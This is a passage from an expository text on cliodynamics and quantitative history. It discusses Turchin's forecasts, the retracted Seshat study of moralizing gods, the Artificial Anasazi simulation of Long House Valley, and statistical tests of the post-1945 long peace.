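Those decades are over and the Saudi state is still there. Its debt fell to under 2 per cent of GDP in 2014 and had risen only to about 30 per cent by 2024. The 2006 paper did say that the timing depended on the price of oil, which was very high for much of the period. A fair test would be to run the 2006 model with the actual oil prices and see whether it still produces a debt crisis by 2026. If it does, the model is wrong. Otherwise the model could still be right, but the forecast of collapse was largely a forecast of oil prices.

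The rival scenario has been more accurate, although only half of it came true. The government cut fuel subsidies and in 2018 introduced a sales tax, much as the IMF would have advised, but it did not liberalise politics. In 2017 the crown prince locked up princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel. In structural-demographic theory, that would count as a ruler using force to deal with an excess of elites, an outcome that neither scenario included.

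Turchin and Korotayev cite the 2006 paper for its account of retrodiction, but their list of cases supporting the theory does not include Saudi Arabia. In 2020, six years of the forecast period remained.

### What historians object to

In a 2021 *Fireside Friday* post on his blog ACOUP, the historian of Rome Bret Devereaux argues against mathematical history in general. Physicists can ignore single molecules because they are interchangeable, and Turchin's early work on beetles treated insects in much the same way, but people are not interchangeable. By the time of Chinggis Khan, nomads had been fighting on horseback across the steppe for two thousand years, and China had often been divided, yet only he united the whole steppe. His nearest rival, Jamukha, could not have done it because he was too attached to the old clans to promote men on merit. Gunpowder and the Black Death seem to have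 travelled west on the roads that the Mongols opened. Devereaux argues that a general law of history that misses all this has little value as a law.

This argument is strong against claims about the course of centuries but weaker against a forecast for one decade in one country, since one can expect unrest without knowing who will lead it. Accidents still affect events a good deal within a decade. In July 2024 a bullet grazed Trump's ear at a rally in Pennsylvania, and no indicator could have shown how American politics would have changed if it had struck an inch to the side.

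Devereaux's objection about evidence seems harder to answer. Estimates of the population of Roman Italy run from about 5 million to 15 or 20 million. Historians have only one figure for the number of equestrians, the top Roman property class. It is for 225 BC and comes from an author who may have miscalculated. Nobody can detect modest growth in the elite from such data. Devereaux says a scholar who already believes in elite overproduction will read it into the sources.

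Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises, three of them Roman, that scholars have studied with the theory. They call most of these valid tests because the data were new to the theory. The list is also weak because almost everything in it is a crisis. To show that pressure leads to breakdown, one also needs periods when pressure was high and no breakdown followed. Turchin's colleagues have started to collect some. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) find that most past crises ended in violence and institutional breakdown, while a few societies defused theirs with reforms. But they too chose their cases by looking for crises, or near-crises, that had already occurred.

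Devereaux also complains that Turchin makes confident predictions to journalists and then says that prediction is overrated. Devereaux quotes the words "almost guaranteed" from an interview in The Atlantic.

The biologist Michael Rose had written that human creativity defeats detailed theories of history. In August 2026, Turchin (2026) replied in *Human Unpredictability is Overrated* that chaos limits long-range forecasts and free will has little to do with it. Most of life depends on cooperation, he argues, which makes people predictable to one another. A judo fighter with a pattern gets thrown, but a dance partner without one is useless. Groups are often easier to predict than individuals. Nobody can say who will commit suicide tomorrow, but the American total for 2026 is predictable with a small margin of error.

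Suicides are a misleading comparison for political violence. The suicide total is steady because most of those deaths have little to do with one another, whereas riots spread. In Turchin's account of civil conflict, one act of violence provokes the next, like a forest fire. In his 2012 data, 48 per cent of events killed one person and fewer than 1 per cent killed a hundred or more, but the rare large events dominate the totals. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, with 168 deaths, produced a peak for the whole decade. Turchin fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.08. A power law with an exponent below 3 has no finite variance, so adding more years does not steady the total as it does for suicides.

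Turchin also replies to Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Three geneticists independently rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900, which suggests that discoveries come when a society is ready for them. The number of transistors on a chip has also followed Moore's law for decades. Moore's law shows that the pace of a technology can be predictable, but it did not predict what people would do with the chips, including organising protests on their phones.

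Turchin has narrowed his claims about how crises end. In a May 2025 post, "How Do Societies End 'End Times'?", he wrote that societies enter a crisis by a constrained path but can leave it in many ways. Reformers, bad luck and people like Chinggis Khan can therefore affect the outcome. The theory implies that an American crisis has come but does not forecast how it will end.

Turchin and his colleagues are adapting the theory to twelve more present-day countries and plan to publish forecasts for the coming decades. These forecasts will test the theory best if the model predicts calm in some of the twelve countries and if someone outside the group counts the incidents of unrest.

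## Moralizing gods and complex societies: treating separate histories as repeated trials

Turchin's forecast for the 2020s rested on the history of one country. Researchers can also get around the lack of repetition by comparing many histories. Egypt, China, Italy and Peru all went from villages to states, and each can count as one trial of how states grow. Researchers can then test a theory that one change causes another by checking whether the supposed cause came first in most of the trials.

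The best-known study of this kind tested whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped large societies to form. *Nature* published it in 2019. Turchin and the other authors retracted it in 2021 because of how they had handled missing data.

### Two accounts of the same association

People in a village know one another and soon catch a thief, but in an empire cheats can hide among strangers. *Religion and Morality*, a review by Ryan McKay and the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, describes the psychologist Ara Norenzayan's theory that belief in powerful gods who watch and punish people helped societies overcome this problem. In his view, the belief discouraged cheating even when no neighbour was looking, so groups with such gods grew and their beliefs spread. Scholars call this the Big Gods hypothesis.

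The rival account is that large societies formed by other means and took up moralizing gods later. Both accounts explain why large societies tend to have such gods, so this association cannot show which account is right, but the order of events might.

In an earlier study, Joseph Watts and colleagues tested whether moralizing religion came before or after political complexity in Austronesia, the island societies between Madagascar and Easter Island. According to Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity*, a general belief in supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity there, while supreme gods came after it.

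### Lining up twelve histories

Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, studied the question worldwide using Seshat, the databank that also holds Turchin's list of violent events. Its research assistants record what historians and archaeologists know in standard entries, such as the size of a capital city or the use of coins, and specialists review them. The project's founders divided the world into ten parts and chose three regions in each: one where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late, and one in between. They published the list of 30 regions before collecting any data, so they could not have picked regions to suit the result. For each region, Seshat describes whichever society held it at the turn of each century, from the first farmers to industrialization or colonial rule. The study covered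 414 societies over 10,000 years.

To score complexity, the team combined 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, government and writing. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures as much as possible of the variation among societies. The resulting score captured 76 per cent of it. They scaled the score so that the Early Woodland people of Illinois, around 400 BC, were at 0 and Qing China, around 1900, was at 1.

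A society counted as having moralizing gods if its people believed in a creator or ruler of the universe who enforced human morality, or in any supernatural force, such as karma, that punished unfairness, broken agreements or disloyalty to the group. Gods who punished only neglected sacrifices did not count.

Twenty regions had evidence of such beliefs before colonial rule, the earliest from Egypt around 2800 BC. Twelve of these also had complexity scores from before and after the date when the gods appeared. The team lined up the twelve histories so that this date was year 0 in each. They compared how fast complexity grew in the century before year 0 and in the century after, then repeated the comparison for two centuries on each side, three centuries and so on, up to two thousand years.

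Societies grew more than five times as fast before year 0 as after it, whereas growth should have sped up if moralizing gods helped societies to grow. In ten of the twelve regions, the gods appeared within a century of the society's passing a score of 0.6, which corresponds to roughly a million people. Whitehouse and his co-authors suggested that moralizing gods helped to hold such "megasocieties" together but did not create them. Frequent or centrally controlled rituals appeared on average about 1,100 years before the gods, so they thought that how people worshipped mattered more at first than which gods they worshipped.

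This was a better test than most in the study of history. Norenzayan had published his hypothesis before the team coded the data, and the two accounts made opposite predictions, much as in the design Turchin had proposed in 2011.

The statistics overstated the evidence, however. The main significance test treated 200 comparisons as separate observations, but they came from only twelve regions, and each region's two-century comparison included its one-century comparison. Later versions of the Big Gods hypothesis hold that the gods helped large societies to consolidate. Slower growth after year 0 does not refute these versions either, because a society that already rules an empire has less room to grow.

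### How "unknown" became "absent"

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the code behind the result. The original analysis used 801 observations of belief, each for one region in one century. In 490 of them, or 61 per cent, Seshat's entry was "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code changed all of these to "absent", which the original article did not mention. Only one of the twelve regions, the middle Yellow River valley in China, had a recorded absence before the gods' first appearance.

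The following table describes an invented region where belief in moralizing gods begins in century 4, but no written evidence of the belief survives from before century 6.

| Century | Complexity | What people believe | Surviving evidence | Entry if "unknown" becomes "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | No moralizing gods | Unknown | Absent |
| 2 | 0.22 | No moralizing gods | Unknown | Absent |
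| 3 | 0.25 | No moralizing gods | Unknown | Absent |
| 4 | 0.30 | Moralizing gods | Unknown | Absent |
| 5 | 0.50 | Moralizing gods | Unknown | Absent |
| 6 | 0.60 | Moralizing gods | Present | Present |
| 7 | 0.64 | Moralizing gods | Present | Present |
| 8 | 0.66 | Moralizing gods | Present | Present |

In the last column, the gods first appear in century 6. Complexity rose by 0.30 in the two centuries before that and by 0.06 in the two centuries after, so growth seems to have been five times as fast before the gods. But the belief really began in century 4, after a rise of 0.08 and before a rise of 0.30, which supports the opposite theory. A researcher who leaves the entries as "unknown" learns only that the belief began in century 6 or earlier, which is too little to tell whether the belief or the rapid growth came first.

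Adding more regions does not cancel this error, because the error always dates moralizing gods too late. Writing mostly comes with large states, so evidence of belief tends to begin when a society is already complex. Studies of Polynesian religion suggest that, well before Europeans came, people in Hawai'i believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing. The 2019 data put the first appearance of this belief at the arrival of Europeans, who wrote it down.

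Beheim's team then moved the first appearance of moralizing gods back by one century in all twelve regions and repeated the comparison over seven centuries on either side. This reversed the result, with complexity growing faster after the gods appeared.

Patrick Savage, who had run the original statistics, replied to an early version of the critique in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* (2019). He pointed out that conquerors or missionaries had brought moralizing gods to six of the twelve regions. The Persian empire brought Zoroastrianism to what is now Pakistan, for example, so it makes no sense to assume the religion was there a century earlier.

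Savage was right about that, but his point also weakens the original result. When an empire annexes a region, Seshat's entry for the region switches from the small society that lived there to the empire. In three of the six, the population jumped from a few thousand to about 20 million within a century. The data then show a sudden leap in complexity followed by new gods, but because the leap came from conquest, these regions are not evidence about what makes societies grow.

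That leaves six regions. Beheim's team found no clear difference in these regions between growth before and after moralizing gods appeared. When they moved the dates of the gods' appearance back by 300 years, growth was faster afterward. Savage compared the regions one at a time and found that a 300-year shift changed which period had faster growth in only two of the six. Changing the result in three regions took a shift of 500 years, which he called an extremely large margin of error.

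Whether 500 years is large depends on how long a belief can go unrecorded. Beheim's team estimated the gap at 958 years, give or take 210, using a model that left out the unknown entries. But that model has the opposite bias. The team reports a correlation of 0.97 between missing entries and entries that the 2019 analysis treated as absent. With 490 of 801 entries unknown, this implies that the other 311 included only about a dozen absences. A model fitted almost entirely to societies known to have moralizing gods will predict them nearly everywhere, including in small societies that left no records.

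The critique showed that the data could not support the 2019 conclusion, but it did not establish that moralizing gods came first. The critics seem to have moved towards that view themselves. Their first version was titled *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies*, while the published title makes no claim about the order.

### The retraction and the new analysis

*Nature* took about 21 months to accept the critique, and the authors retracted the original article in July 2021. In their notice, reprinted by Retraction Watch (2021), they accepted that they should have entered "absent" or "inferred absent" in the databank where they had grounds to, instead of converting unknowns during the analysis. They also wrote that refined data still strongly supported their conclusions. Beheim told the site that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness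 about how much data was missing.

*Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021) is a corrected version with the same main finding. *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper with a larger set of causes, describes the new coding in detail.

An entry of "inferred absent" now records a judgement made with a specialist, with a written reason that others can challenge. For the Paris Basin before Roman rule, the reviewers inferred that morality between people was not the main concern of religion, because it was not the main concern of any known polytheistic religion in pre-Christian Europe. They extended this inference back to the Bell Beaker period, more than two thousand years earlier. They also inferred that people there believed in punishment for oath-breakers, because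 related oath formulas survive in many Indo-European languages. They had no such grounds for the Mande people of the inland Niger delta, so they left the entry as unknown.

The new measure is also a graded score based on seven features, such as whether punishment is certain, whether it extends to rulers, and whether ordinary people hold the belief. A religion with all seven scores 1, and each missing feature halves the score, so a religion with five features scores 0.25.

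Nineteen regions passed a threshold of about 200,000 people, the point at which societies in the data tend to become states. On average, the shift to strongly moralizing religion came about 300 years later. The team also tested which conditions in one century helped to predict complexity in the next, given how complex the society already was. Cavalry, military technology and productive farming did. They also helped to predict moralizing religion, but complexity and moralizing religion did not help to predict each other. Turchin and his colleagues concluded that competition in war, supported by farming, drove both and that neither caused the other, though they allowed that the real cause might be something else associated with cavalry and weapons.

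The order still depends on which beliefs one counts. In the new data, the first trace of moralizing punishment appears on average about 1,000 years (median 450) before morality becomes a religion's main concern. If strongly moralizing religion came 300 years after the threshold, the first traces probably came before the threshold in many regions, which would agree with what Watts found in Austronesia. The team checked whether these first traces predicted later growth in complexity and found no effect.

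The inferred entries remain in dispute. In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) maintain that the origins of these beliefs are unresolved. They objected that Seshat had replaced most of its missing values with inferred absences that had no basis in the record. They also argued, from a simulation, that the statistical method could not detect evolutionary causes. In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) replied that the critics had not consulted the published reasons for the entries, which run to more than 400 pages, and that the simulation made deeply flawed assumptions about how the data arose. In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) answered three more critiques of the 2019 article and again found the Big Gods hypothesis inadequate.

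The evidence that strongly moralizing religions came late is fairly good, since they leave temples, texts and priesthoods behind. The evidence that weaker moralizing beliefs did nothing to help societies grow is poorer, because it depends on the centuries with the thinnest records. Turchin's team reached the same conclusions when they ran their analysis without the inferred entries, but they warned that this version gives too much weight to later and better-known societies. *Gods are watching and so what?* avoids the gaps in historical records by studying living people in 15 cultures, but such studies cannot show whether moralizing gods or complex societies came first.

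### Neighbours are not separate trials

Societies trade, conquer and convert one another, so their histories are not independent trials the way coin tosses are. If ten kingdoms share a religion because one missionary order visited them all, they are closer to one trial than ten. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 in response to Edward Tylor's comparison of marriage customs across some 350 peoples.

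Seshat's founders reduced the problem by spreading their regions around the world. Both the 2019 and the 2021 analyses also corrected for it by including neighbours in the equation. In simplified form, with every quantity on the right taken from a century earlier,

> belief here = a + b × (belief here) + c × Σ e^(−distance/1,000 km) × (belief there) + h × Σ w × (belief there) + g × (conditions here) + chance

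The sums run over all the other regions. A region 500 km away has a weight of 0.61, one 1,000 km away 0.37 and one 3,000 km away 0.05. The number w measures shared ancestry through language, and is 1 if two societies speak the same language, 0.5 if their languages are closely related, 0.25 if they belong only to the same wider family, and 0 otherwise. If a region adopts moralizing gods just after its neighbours do, the terms for neighbours account for the change, which reduces the estimated effect of local conditions such as cavalry.

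This correction works only as well as distance and language serve as proxies for real contact. Islam reached the inland Niger delta, in Mali, by around 1100, along trade routes across the Sahara. Seshat's sample has no region in north-west Africa, and the nearest sampled region that already had Islam was Upper Egypt, about 4,000 km away. Upper Egypt's weight in the equation is about 0.02, so the model hardly accounts for where the religion came from.

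The correction also cannot add independent cases. Critics reduced the twelve histories to six by excluding conquests and missions. Even among those six, Susiana, in south-western Iran, may not be independent, because its earliest moralizing god was Shamash, the sun god of neighbouring Mesopotamia.

Studies that share a databank are not independent of one another either. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in the field and found that about 30 per cent engage with Seshat. They regard the retraction as showing how much such work depends on decisions about coding and missing data.

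### What the comparison allows anyone to forecast

The 2021 results suggest that if Seshat's researchers add new regions, large states should usually appear there before strongly moralizing religions, by a few centuries on average. If the researchers recorded this expectation before coding the regions, it would be a proper retrodiction. It would apply to the regions as a group, because the lag varied greatly among those already studied.

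The results do not support forecasts about religion today. The data for each society end when it industrialized or came under colonial rule, and cameras, police and identity cards now provide much of the monitoring that the theory attributes to belief in gods. The 2019 study tested whether moralizing gods helped societies to grow, but not what happens when a large society stops believing in them. Forecasting the effects of declining religion would require cases of decline, and Turchin's team found that decreases in moralizing belief were much rarer than increases.

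The dates of first appearance will probably tend to move earlier as scholars find and reread texts, since a new find can show that a belief is older than the known evidence but can rarely show that it is younger. Critics have already proposed an earlier date for China, placing the first evidence in the late Shang period, a century before the 2019 date. When Savage recalculated the result for China with the earlier date, complexity had still grown faster before the gods appeared than after. Revisions of several centuries in two or three of the other five regions would matter much more.

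## A computer simulation of one abandoned valley: the Artificial Anasazi model

Comparing societies is difficult when they have traded with, converted or conquered one another. A researcher can instead simulate a single society on a computer, running the simulation many times and changing one condition at a time. The best-known simulation of this kind is of Long House Valley in north-eastern Arizona, whose farmers all left around 1300.

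The valley covers 96 square kilometres of what is now the Navajo reservation. Maize arrived there around 1800 BC. The people who grew it were ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, and archaeologists long called their culture Anasazi. Dean, Epstein and colleagues describe a survey of the whole valley, which lets archaeologists estimate how many households lived there each year. The population grew unevenly from AD 800, was large in the twelfth century and fell quickly before the valley emptied. Archaeologists have blamed failed harvests, disease and violence, but none of these alone explains why everyone left.

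### Harvests and households

Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002), in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, simulated the valley from 800 to 1350. They first took a yearly drought index from tree rings and a record of changes in groundwater from sediments and pollen. Using these and the relation between drought and crop yields in nearby Colorado, they estimated how much maize each hectare could have produced each year.

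They then added households as agents, units in a program that each follow their own rules. They took the rules from studies of later Pueblo communities and other subsistence farmers. Each simulated year goes roughly as follows.

1. A household of five people harvests its plot, eats 800 kg of maize and stores any surplus for up to two years.
2. In April it adds its store to the harvest it expects, judging by last year's. A household with 300 kg in store and an expected harvest of 450 kg is 50 kg short, so it moves.
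3. It takes the nearest free plot that should yield at least 800 kg and settles close by, on poorer land near water.
4. If no plot qualifies, the household leaves the valley.
5. From the age of 16 it has a one-in-eight chance each year of splitting, when a daughter marries and starts a new household with a third of the stored grain.
6. It dies out at about 30.

These rules leave out chiefs, religion, war and the attraction of other places, so the simulation tests how far farming and family life alone can account for the valley's history.

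### What the simulation matched and missed

An earlier version had the right general shape but far too many people, and whenever the team changed the households' settings to reduce the population, it collapsed too early. For the 2002 version, they let households differ in when they died, when they stopped having daughters and how often they split. This added six adjustable numbers, for a total of eight with the average harvest and its variation. The team then searched for the combination that brought the simulated number of households closest to the archaeological estimates.

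The tuned model followed the archaeological curve closely, but it had too few households in the first 200 years and somewhat too many at the peak just after 1100. Axtell and his co-authors concluded that their purely environmental account "goes a long way toward explaining this history".

The population match is a weak test of that account. The team tuned the settings on the whole population record, so the fit is an accommodation. They published the best single run, although the average of 15 runs looked much the same. The fit also required cutting the reconstructed harvests by 40 per cent. The real harvests may have been that much smaller, or the cut may make up for something missing from the model. The population curve is compatible with either explanation.

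The settlement map is better evidence, because the search for the eight numbers used only the total number of households. In the simulation, as in the valley, settlements clustered along the boundaries between zones of land and moved gradually northwards. However, the team knew the real map when they wrote the rules, and the simulated locations matched it better in some years than in others.

The simulation's main failure is that a reduced but substantial population remains in small northern settlements after 1300, when the real valley was empty. Axtell and colleagues took the difference as a measure of the social reasons for leaving. They suggested that the remaining people may have been too few to keep up their institutions and so decided together to leave, or that disease and hunger killed more people than the model allowed for.

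The inference is reasonable, but it depends little on the household rules. Simulated households stay as long as some plot can feed them, so the simulated people remaining after 1300 show only that a few such plots were left. The number of those plots depends on the harvest level, which the team had chosen to fit the population curve.

### The harvest record without the households

Marco Janssen rebuilt the model to find out which parts of it produced the fit. Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, had to choose between the published description and the program, because they disagreed on details such as whether households eat month by month or year by year. He followed the program. In his notation, a plot's basic harvest is

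> harvest = y × q × H

Here y is the yield in kilograms for that zone of the valley and that year's weather, q is the quality of the plot, and H is the harvest adjustment, which the 2002 team set at 0.6.

Janssen then compared the full model with a much simpler calculation. For each year he counted the plots that could feed one household and took that number, the valley's carrying capacity, as the population. This calculation has no families, moves or marriages. It fitted the record nearly as well, and he concluded that simulating household behaviour improved the fit only modestly. When he tuned the simple calculation by itself using one measure of error, he got a harvest adjustment of 0.56 and a variation of 0.4, the same values he got by tuning the full model.

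Those two numbers matter so much because they determine how many plots can support anyone. The table shows the share of plots that reach 800 kg, based on the yields that *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* lists for the northern and middle valley. It assumes that plot quality follows a bell curve centered on 1, with the variation setting as its standard deviation.

| Weather | Yield, y (kg per hectare) | Original settings (H = 1, variation 0.1) | Tuned settings (H = 0.6, variation 0.4) |
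|---|---|---|---|
| Severe drought | 617 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Drought | 719 | 13% | 2% |
| Ordinary | 821 | 60% | 6% |
| Wet | 988 | 97% | 19% |
| Very wet | 1,153 | over 99% | 35% |

Under the original settings, most of this land could feed a family in an ordinary year, which explains why the early simulations were overcrowded. Cutting the harvest setting to 0.6 without raising the variation would leave almost no plots that could feed a family in an ordinary year. Raising the variation as well keeps a few very good plots. Together, the two changes bring the simulated population down to roughly the right size, and the weather record then produces most of its rises and falls.

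The simulated households add little to the model's results, probably because they multiply so fast. Each household has a one-in-eight chance of splitting each year between the ages of 16 and 30, so on average it founds nearly two others in its lifetime. When good land is free, the number of households can double about every 25 years. The population soon fills the available plots and then mostly rises and falls with the number of plots.

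### A baseline with the same inputs

Janssen's comparison is the central test for any simulation of a single history. Simple baselines such as "no change" or "the party in power wins again" are too easy to beat here, because the simulation receives 550 years of information about harvests. A program that uses those data badly may still produce a curve of the right shape. To find out what a theory contributes, a researcher has to give the same data to a rival without the theory and compare their errors:

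> gain = 1 − (squared error of the simulation)/(squared error of the baseline)

Suppose, with invented figures, that guessing the average population every year gives a total squared error of 1,000, predicting from the number of plots gives 300, and the full simulation gives 240. The simulation then reduces the error by 76 per cent compared with the average but by only 20 per cent compared with the plot count. The 20 per cent measures what the rules contribute, while the 76 per cent also includes the contribution of the data.

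The baseline needs to be as adjustable as the simulation, or the comparison favours the simulation. It can also include some theory. Counting plots assumes that people fill whatever land can feed them, a strong claim about history that seems to have been roughly right in Long House Valley until the last decades. The record mostly supports this claim and provides little support for the detailed account of how families behaved.

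### Opposite rules that fit equally well

In 2010, Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky examined the model's settings using a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. They let it change many settings at once and found that moving several of them by no more than 10 per cent from their tuned values could produce a completely different simulated history.

Quite different settings can also fit well. In the best settings Stonedahl found, households die out at 40 to 50 years old and each person needs 185 kg of maize, compared with around 30 years old and 160 kg in the 2002 version.

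The model's rules are even less certain than its settings. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, replaced the rule that a household moves to the nearest free plot. Their program combined nine considerations, including soil quality, distance and the presence of neighbours, into new rules and kept those that best fitted the population record. They ran this search twenty times. The table shows some of the winning rules with their errors (lower is better). Searches that ended with the same rule share a row.

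| Rule for choosing a new plot | Error |
|---|---|
| Nearest free plot (the original rule, best published fit) | 734 |
| Farthest free plot | 728, 753 |
| A plot in a different zone | 715, 724, 730, 753 |
| Best soil | 706, 729 |
| Highest yield last year | 714 |
| A mixture of six considerations | 687 |

A rule that sends families to the farthest plot fits about as well as one that sends them to the nearest. The errors for a single rule, moving to a different zone, range from 715 to 753, a spread nearly as wide as the gap between the original rule and the best one. This would be expected if the harvest data largely determine how well the model fits.

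Gunaratne and Garibay go further, claiming that their results falsify the idea that households cared only about distance, and that people probably sought good soil and company. In 100 runs with slightly varied settings, rules that favoured good soil had clearly lower errors than the nearest-plot rule, even though Stonedahl had tuned those settings for the nearest-plot rule. But each search tried up to 5,000 rules against one population curve, with no years held back, so some improvement was likely whatever the farmers did. The study did not check its rules against the settlement map, which would be a better test because families who move to the farthest plot should leave ruins in different places from families who move next door.

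### Beyond the valley

Applying the model to a different place is a harder test than fitting it to Long House Valley. Neighboring Black Mesa has its own archaeological record. People left the mesa around 1150, more than a century before the valley emptied, and many probably moved down into the valley.

In *Simulating Prehistoric Population Dynamics and Adaptive Behavioral Responses to the Environment*, Warren (2018) extended the model to both places. She modeled individual people instead of households, gave them realistic birth and death rates for their ages, and let them migrate between mesa and valley. In 2,000 runs, the simulated mesa had far too few people and the valley too many. Droughts early in the simulation drove families off the mesa, and they never returned, but the real mesa's population grew fastest after the hard years of the early eleventh century.

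No single set of model settings suited both places. The model fitted the valley best when women had 6.4 children on average, and the mesa when they had 8.0. The simulated shift of population from mesa to valley also came too early. It was clearest when women had 5.3 children, which put it at about 1075, and higher birth rates moved it further from the real date.

Warren had changed so much of the 2002 model that this was not a clean test of it. She blames the model's failure on the mesa mainly on a simplified reconstruction of the soils and climate there, and on leaving out migrants from other regions. Archaeologists had also estimated the mesa's population only every 25 years, so she had to fill in the rest. But even in the valley itself, where the data are excellent, none of her versions matched the population as well as the original did, although their assumptions about births and deaths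 were more realistic. Part of the original's accuracy may therefore have come from unrealistic assumptions whose errors cancelled out.

The Village Ecodynamics Project has built similar simulations of Pueblo farmers to the north, which Crabtree, Varien and colleagues (2012) review in *Modelling prehispanic Pueblo societies in their ecosystems*. According to *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, the households in a simple version of the project's main model reach the limit of what the land can support around AD 1000. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* reports that the real population kept growing until about 1260, when it reached some 26,000. The simulated households can hardly change how they produce food, while the real ones ground and cooked maize more efficiently and raised more turkeys as game grew scarce. Gunaratne and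 Garibay proposed trying their rules for choosing plots in the project's model, which would test whether those rules hold outside Long House Valley.

Household rules do much less to narrow down the size of a population when there is no population record to tune them against. *Constraining the population size estimates of the pre-Columbian Casarabe Culture* describes a simulation of a vanished society in the Bolivian Amazon under 40 combinations of settings. In the runs that finished, the peak population ranged from 1,000 to 270,000. In four other combinations, it passed 500,000 so quickly that the researchers could not finish the runs.

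### Where large states arose, 1500 BCE to 1500 CE

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates a much larger history, the rise of large states across Africa, Europe and Asia over 3,000 years. In the model, societies gain and lose traits that help very large groups cooperate. These traits are more likely to survive and spread where war is intense, and war is most intense near the Eurasian steppe, from which horse-riding peoples spread military technology.

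The simulation accounted for up to 65 per cent of the variance in where large states existed and for how long. That figure is the gain from the formula above, using a baseline that assigns the same average to every place on the map. When the team removed the spread of military technology from the simulation, the figure fell to 16 per cent.

Removing one mechanism at a time is a useful check, and this result shows that the simulation depends heavily on the steppe, but it is weaker evidence that war spread cooperative traits. Turchin had already noticed that the largest pre-modern empires clustered along the dry belt of Africa and Asia, so he and his colleagues knew the pattern when they built a model with a mechanism centred on the steppe. Any theory that places large states near the steppe would benefit from the same geography, whether it relied on war, trade or the need to organise defence.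 The equivalent of Janssen's plot count would be a simple statistical formula that predicts states from farmland, terrain and distance to the steppe. The simulation would support its account of war and cooperation only to the extent that it predicted better than that formula.

The 65 per cent figure also does not measure how the states behaved. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, points out that the simulation produced thousands of tiny, short-lived states that never existed and missed the sharp growth in the size of empires after 600 BCE. It also had military pressure starting all along the steppe in 1500 BCE, centuries too early.

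In Bennett's own model, horse cavalry spreads slowly from the region north of the Black Sea after 1000 BCE, and states split in civil war when their warrior class outgrows its income. The model accounts for 73 per cent of the variance and reproduces the jump in the size of empires. He calls this retrodiction, but he chose several of the numbers to match the history. For example, he set the population that prompts nomads to form a confederation at about 6 million because this gave the right dates for the Scythians and the Persian empire.

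Unlike a statistical formula, his simulation can also show how differently the same conditions might have turned out. In about one run in eight, the first nomadic confederation appears in east Asia instead of near the Black Sea, sometimes because the early Middle Eastern states happened to expand southwards, away from the steppe. That frequency is only as reliable as the model, which is clearly wrong about Europe and south Asia after 500 CE. It fills both regions with a few huge empires, like those in China, but the historical record shows many smaller states competing there.

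## The long peace since 1945: how many quiet years would show a change

Simulations that replay history many times can also show how often a striking pattern would arise by chance. Researchers have used them to study the absence of war between great powers since 1945, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the "long peace" in 1986.

Gaddis knew that the period was violent. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, quote his list of the period's limited wars, revolutions and civil wars. He was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war for forty years despite many provocations. Steven Pinker made the long peace part of his case that violence has declined for lasting reasons. Sceptics reply that very big wars have always been rare, and that chance alone produces quiet stretches of this length.

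The two sides mostly agree about what has happened since 1945, but disagree about whether the chance of a big war in any given year has fallen. The starting date of the peace is also debatable. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so anyone who counts China as a great power at that time has to date the peace from 1953.

### Waiting for a rare event

Suppose that wars of a certain size start at random, on average once in T years. "At random" here means that the chance is the same every year, however long it has been since the last war. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of a quiet year is then about 1 − 1/T, and the chance of t quiet years in a row is

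> (1 − 1/T)^t ≈ e^(−t/T)

If T is 100, the chance of 80 quiet years is e^(−0.8), or 45 per cent. Researchers usually reject the idea that nothing has changed only when the chance is below 5 per cent. It falls to about that level after 3T quiet years, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05. With T at 100, the peace would have to last some 300 years, until about 2245.

The answer depends heavily on T, which nobody knows well because there have been few such wars. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller put the historical rate at one or two really big wars a century. He said in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* that the peace would have to last about 150 years in all to show a change, which is what the formula gives for two a century. At that rate, there was a 20 per cent chance of no such war in the 81 years since 1945.

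Researchers can treat wars as random even though leaders decide to start them, because researchers cannot see everything that leads to those decisions. Braumoeller compared the problem to a faulty drinks machine. Everything inside it is mechanical, but a customer who cannot see inside can only say how often it delivers a drink.

Eighty quiet years cannot show that nothing has changed, either. If great-power war had become impossible in 1945, eighty years without one would have been certain. If nothing had changed, and T, the average gap between such wars, is 100 years, the chance of eighty quiet years would have been 45 per cent. The quiet years therefore favour the most optimistic theory over no change by a factor of only 2.2, and favour any theory of a smaller change by less.

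### Why a few huge wars make the test harder

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found that a few wars account for most of the deaths, as a few events do in Turchin's data on American violence. Statisticians call this a heavy tail. The figures for 2025 are typical. *UCDP* (2026), from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, lists 65 conflicts involving at least one state, and the war between Russia and Ukraine caused 62 per cent of all the battle deaths.

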